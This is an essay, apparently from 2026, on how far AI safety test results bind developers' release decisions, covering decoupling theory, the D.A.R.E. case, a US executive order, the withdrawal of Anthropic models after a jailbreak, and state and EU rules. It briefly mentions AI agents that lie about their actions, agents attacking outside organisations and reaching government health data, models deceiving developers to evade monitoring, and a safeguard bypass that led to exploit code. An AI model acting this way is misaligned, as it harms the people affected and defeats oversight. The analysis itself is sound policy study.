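In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations create offices, policies and procedures partly because society expects a proper organisation to have them. Having them brings legitimacy, and with it money and support. But rules designed to satisfy outsiders often get in the way of the work, so the organisation keeps the two apart, which sociologists call decoupling. The formal structure stays in place, but staff carry on much as before, and nobody inspects too closely whether their work matches it.

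Some of the evidence fits this view. The twelve frameworks followed a government summit in Seoul in 2024, and they resemble each other partly because companies copied one another. OpenAI acknowledged that it modelled its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports on Anthropic's. The frameworks also tend to be vaguest where they would constrain a company most, such as on how much risk it will accept. But companies also copy ideas because they are useful, and the frameworks may be vague because nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks well.

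The dispute over whether OpenAI still had a preparedness team is a more specific example. Constantin said that separate senior staff within existing teams were now responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI did not contest this, but added that these research leaders all reported to its head of safety. A team that kept its name while its work moved elsewhere would fit Meyer and Rowan's description. But the new arrangement could also give evaluations more influence if it puts risk specialists closer to the people who build the models. There is no public evidence of which happened.

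Other cases don't fit the theory. If OpenAI's framework had been purely for show, the company would have had no reason to accept the research delays of August. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview even went beyond the written rules. Daily decisions differed from formal rules in these two cases as well, but they were stricter than the rules, while the theory predicts that they would be looser.

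Anthropic's removal of the pause commitment is also some evidence against the theory that the frameworks are ceremonial. A company can leave a ceremonial promise in place and ignore it without bad publicity or other harm. Anthropic was willing to take a good deal of criticism to remove this one, which suggests that its leaders thought it might one day bind them. The frameworks are probably more than ceremony, but in the best-known cases the leaders' own judgement influenced the decision at least as much as the text did.

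### Reasons to release and reasons to wait

Commercial pressure can affect that judgement. Anthropic admits in its policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of their post. They also said that OpenAI's own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Investors add to the pressure. Constantin's article linked OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public with the changes to its preparedness team.

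A developer also has selfish reasons to wait. A public failure can damage its reputation, bring lawsuits and drive away talented staff, many of whom joined because they worry about these risks. Business customers don't want an agent that deletes their files or lies about what it has done.

How strong these reasons are depends on who would be hurt. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would mainly have hurt its paying customers, so dropping it made commercial sense even without a threshold. If a model helps a stranger make a weapon, most of the victims are not customers and the company bears only part of the harm, so a written threshold or the threat of liability has to supply more of the reason to withhold the model. In a third case, the GPT-4o update, customers liked the flattery at first, so commercial incentives favoured the fault.

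By this reasoning, bad results on honesty and reliability should stop a launch more easily than bad results on dangerous capabilities. The few public cases are consistent with this. OpenAI cancelled a model over its behaviour, but responded to GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability with safeguards and a short delay. Another explanation is that a filter can keep most users from using a dangerous ability but can't make a dishonest model honest.

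Organisations also give up on AI projects for many reasons other than safety. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied decisions not to build an AI system, or to stop building or using one. They sorted the reasons they found in about 160 papers, reports and articles into six groups: ethical concerns, feedback from people such as employees and users, technical difficulties, changes within the organisation, lack of resources, and legal worries. They then compared these with cases from a public database of AI incidents and a survey of people who work on AI.

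They found that reasons unrelated to ethics often drove the decision. A system might cost too much to run, lose its sponsor among the managers or not work well enough. Most of the organisations they considered are not racing to build the most advanced models, so the findings may not carry over fully to those that are. But the findings suggest that a safety result has more effect when executives already have other doubts about a product. Those other doubts also make it harder to tell whether the safety result changed the decision, because a company that drops an expensive and unpopular model can truthfully mention its bad safety scores even if they weren't the reason.

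OpenAI says safety is winning some of these arguments. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, it said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. This is plausible, given the weeks it spent on GPT-6 Astra's safeguards and the version it shelved. But the day before, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, its second flagship model in under eleven weeks. Any slowdown was relative to a schedule that only people inside the company have seen.

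## Can governments make results binding?

A company's leaders can rewrite a safety framework or accept a risk that their advisers warned about. They have less choice if a government or funder requires them to act on a result. Researchers call this "imposed use", a term from a study of an American drug education programme that schools kept for years after evaluators had found little sign that it worked.

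### The D.A.R.E. programme

Drug Abuse Resistance Education, or D.A.R.E., began in 1983 and sent police officers into schools to teach children to refuse drugs. It became the most popular programme of its kind in the United States. *US state government and DARE*, by Petrosino, Birkeland and colleagues, reports that evaluations consistently cast doubt on whether it had any lasting effect on teenagers' drug use. The programme still kept expanding through much of the 1990s. Rosenbaum (2007) thought the evidence was strong enough to justify ending it or cutting it back sharply.

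In *An Alternate Route to Policy Influence* (2005), Carol Weiss, Erin Murphy-Graham and Sarah Birkeland studied what finally changed. They interviewed people involved in school district decisions across four states, and asked how each district had decided to keep or drop D.A.R.E. and whether evaluations had played a part. In the companion study, Petrosino and colleagues interviewed 30 people about the role of state governments. Both studies relied on people's own accounts of their decisions.

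Weiss and her colleagues found that conditions on federal funding led school districts to drop D.A.R.E., which evaluations alone had mostly failed to do. From 1998, the US Department of Education required districts that used its drug prevention grants to choose programmes with evidence of effectiveness. It later published a list of programmes that met its standard, and D.A.R.E. was not on it. Districts that had kept D.A.R.E. for years despite unfavourable evaluations then replaced it with programmes from the list, which they could do without reading the evaluations or agreeing with them.

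Weiss and her colleagues had spent years wishing that officials would pay more attention to evaluations, but they worried about forced use. Some of the listed programmes had little evidence behind them, and much of it came from the programmes' developers. A programme that worked in a trial might also fail in a district with different pupils and teachers. A poor evaluation does limited damage when people are free to ignore it, but a funder can impose it on everyone at once.

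### The June executive order

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

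The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under it, developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before they released a model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. Because this access came before even a limited release, the government could get results while a developer still had time to act on them.

But the order set no consequence for a bad result, and one clause barred its use to create a mandatory licensing scheme. Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress, and the order did not invoke any. A developer could therefore share a model, learn that officials were alarmed and release it anyway.

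The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters a good deal to UK AISI, which tests American models before release.

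### How Anthropic came to withdraw two models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a different power to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 off the market three days after their release.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the decision to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

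Accounts of the following day differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the government can use such a letter to impose export controls on one named company. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. It had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

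This is a clear case of imposed use, because Anthropic thought the finding did not justify the action it took. Amazon's technique had led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions software defenders normally ask.

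The government did not publish its own analysis of the jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it.

### Was the jailbreak the real reason?

The jailbreak explains the timing of the order well. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, and a source close to the company told Axios that the government had not objected to the launch. The order came a day after Amazon's call.

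The jailbreak explains the contents of the order less well. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had been released without the hacking safeguards that Amazon bypassed in Fable 5. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick gave a broader reason in his letter, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Officials could have worried about that without any jailbreak.

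The administration had other grievances. Herrera and Nolan describe a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that officials had approved to use Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. According to the Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had labelled the company a supply chain risk.

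The jailbreak probably triggered a step that some officials already wanted. Public evidence does not show how much the feud with the Pentagon contributed. The administration does not seem to have weighed the finding for long. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had conducted no review and that none was required.

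Tests also played a part in the models' return. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reported that researchers at CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that report is accurate, CAISI's results supported restoring the models but also cast doubt on the decision to withdraw them.

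On 26 June, the Commerce Department let a list of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW reported that Lutnick's conditions went well beyond fixing the jailbreak, requiring Anthropic to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

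### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies on 26 June, with the government approving each one. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

The evidence of what OpenAI would have done otherwise is unusually good. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes a post Sam Altman wrote that day, which said the preview replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected officials to approve each customer.

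A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). OpenAI's own results partly support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the largest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated Sol below its Critical threshold.

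The government and OpenAI could agree on these results and still disagree about what to do. OpenAI's framework allowed it to release a model below Critical if the safeguards were sufficient. Officials seem to have compared the model with Mythos, but they had not published a score or definition for when a model was too close to it. The classified tests that Trump had ordered were not due until August.

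Test results probably mattered more here than in Anthropic's case, because the restriction followed from what the model could do and OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration. But OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a rival's best models, so it had a strong reason to agree to a request that was formally voluntary.

Officials approved the wider launch on 7 July after more testing by CAISI and meetings with OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). No public account gives CAISI's results or the standard OpenAI had to meet. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing up to the launch, so the standard presumably did not require unbreakable safeguards.

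### What the law requires

The June interventions depended on officials' discretion. Lawmakers in three states and the European Union have written rules that apply to every large developer, but most of these rules require disclosure and leave the release decision to the company.

| Rule | What a developer must do about a bad test result | Can the result block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Include it in a public summary of its risk assessments | Only if the developer's own framework says so |
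| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Handle it as its published framework requires | Only if the developer's own framework says so |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Be ready to account for it in a yearly independent audit, from 2028 | The audit is not tied to a launch |
| EU Code of Practice, under the AI Act | Judge it against risk limits set in advance, and report to the EU's AI Office | Yes, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable; the European Commission can also step in |

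SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If Larch's framework rules out releasing a model above a certain biology score, releasing one anyway breaks the law, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. This makes Larch's promise more binding, but Larch can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that never promised to halt a release over a high score does not violate this requirement by releasing the model.

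California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. A developer that discovers deception through such a test before release doesn't have to file an incident report, although the result may still belong in its published summary.

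New York came closest to a ban when its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is small compared with what such a company might lose by delaying a major model.

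Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could discover that a company had ignored a bad result, but this might happen months after the launch. The audits could still affect later releases if executives expect an outsider to check how they handled each warning.

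The EU goes furthest in making results binding. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and companies that sign it commit to going ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, by criteria they set themselves. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine developers and to make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It does not approve each model beforehand, so the company is still the first to see a bad result before launch.

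Even reporting duties can be hard to enforce. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a May 2026 incident that OpenAI did not report under the Act. It involved RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI has also not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks this may be partly because the scope of the duty is unclear.

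A federal law might not close the gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in June, OpenAI proposed writing the three states' rules into federal law, overriding state laws and strengthening CAISI. This would apply the same duties nationwide, but copying the state rules would not by itself let an official stop a release because of a bad result.

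### The case against leaving it to companies

The day after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson (2026) praised the decision in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* but objected that it had been left to OpenAI. Jackson argued that a company has strong financial reasons to have the best model on the market. Some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI kept making careful choices, Google, Meta or SpaceX's AI division might see an opportunity to catch up by ignoring similar results.

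Jackson also had specific doubts about OpenAI. The company's agents had repeatedly attacked outside organisations, and it had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that the agents had accessed government medical data. OpenAI had promised to keep working on the model that became GPT-6.1 Astra, and the public had only the company's word that it would do so safely.

The strongest argument for governments making results binding is that a company bears only part of the harm from a dangerous model, so it can understand a test result perfectly and still release a model that the public would want held back. A government can in principle consider all of the harm. This argument doesn't depend on OpenAI's record.

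Some developers accept that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. Anthropic took this position in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night it withdrew its models. It wanted a transparent and fair process, set out in law and based on technical facts. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress similarly proposed a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

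### Can officials judge the results?

A government that can block releases needs people who can interpret the tests, and the events of June were not encouraging. According to the source close to Anthropic, the government tested and approved Fable 5, then reversed that decision within days, after a report from another company.

CAISI has also had trouble with its leadership. In April, Transformer relayed a report that the Commerce Department had lined up Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre, then dropped Burns during the hiring process. Anthropic has since promised staff and computing power to support government testing. This should improve the tests, but it also makes the government more dependent on a company whose models it may need to restrict.

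Governments may also lack the legal tools. Export controls normally apply to goods and technology that leave the country, but Anthropic's customers used its models remotely. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A developer more willing to fight the letter might have gone to court, and a loss there would have made it harder for the government to act on a more serious result later.

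These weaknesses are good reasons to fund CAISI and write a proper law. They are less convincing as reasons to leave release decisions to companies permanently, since aviation and medicines regulators also had to build their expertise.

### Political misuse and secrecy

A more troubling objection is that governments can also make symbolic use of test results. An administration that wants to punish a company can almost always find a jailbreak, because testers have found one in nearly every model they have attacked for long enough. The James Madison Institute warned that officials with power over a developer's revenue can extract concessions, which could eventually include limits on speech. Conner imagined an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the other.

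Nobody has shown that either of these things happened. But because the government had already fought with Anthropic, it is hard to rule out that officials treated the company more harshly than they would have treated a friendlier one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system".

Secrecy makes the suspicion harder to dispel. It makes sense to keep some tests classified, because publishing them could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the hacking tests secret but publishing a measure of computing power or ability that tells developers whether the government will review their model. Without a published measure of this kind, a company whose model is held back can't show that officials let a rival release an equally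 dangerous one.

Anthropic has begun drafting one possible standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's finding would probably score low on the first criterion if older models really could do the same work. Companies that sell AI models benefit from a lenient scale, so a government would need to check the scores and set its own threshold for intervening.

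### Would binding results lead to less testing?

A company may prefer not to test a model if a bad result could block its launch. Suppose a law barred Larch from releasing any model that its own test flagged, but did not require the test. The test would flag 114 out of 1,000 models like Larch's, and Larch loses 5 units when it holds a model back, so it would lose 0.57 units on average by running the test. The test would also stop 16 dangerous models out of 1,000, each of which would do 100 units of harm. That would prevent 1.6 units of harm on average, which makes the test well worth running for society as a whole.

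But if Larch's leaders count only a quarter of the harm, the test is worth 0.4 units to them, so they would do better to skip it. Without the law, they might have run the test, since they could have ignored a flag or responded with a cheap safeguard.

Outsiders could also become more cautious about looking for flaws and reporting them. Amazon told Anthropic about a flaw and mentioned it to officials. Within about a day, Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested at least $13 billion, had lost its best products. Herrera and Nolan report that some Amazon employees joked that Amazon had "snitched". The next company to find a jailbreak in a partner's model might tell only the partner, or stop looking. No public evidence shows that this has happened.

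A law can remove much of this incentive by requiring the test and treating a missing result like a bad one. Larch would then gain nothing by skipping the test, but it could still run the test badly, so someone else would have to run or repeat it. The law could also let Larch respond to a flag by adding safeguards and retesting, and forbid the release only if the safeguards failed. Larch would lose 1 unit by adding safeguards and 5 by holding the model back, so its leaders would have less to fear from finding a problem.
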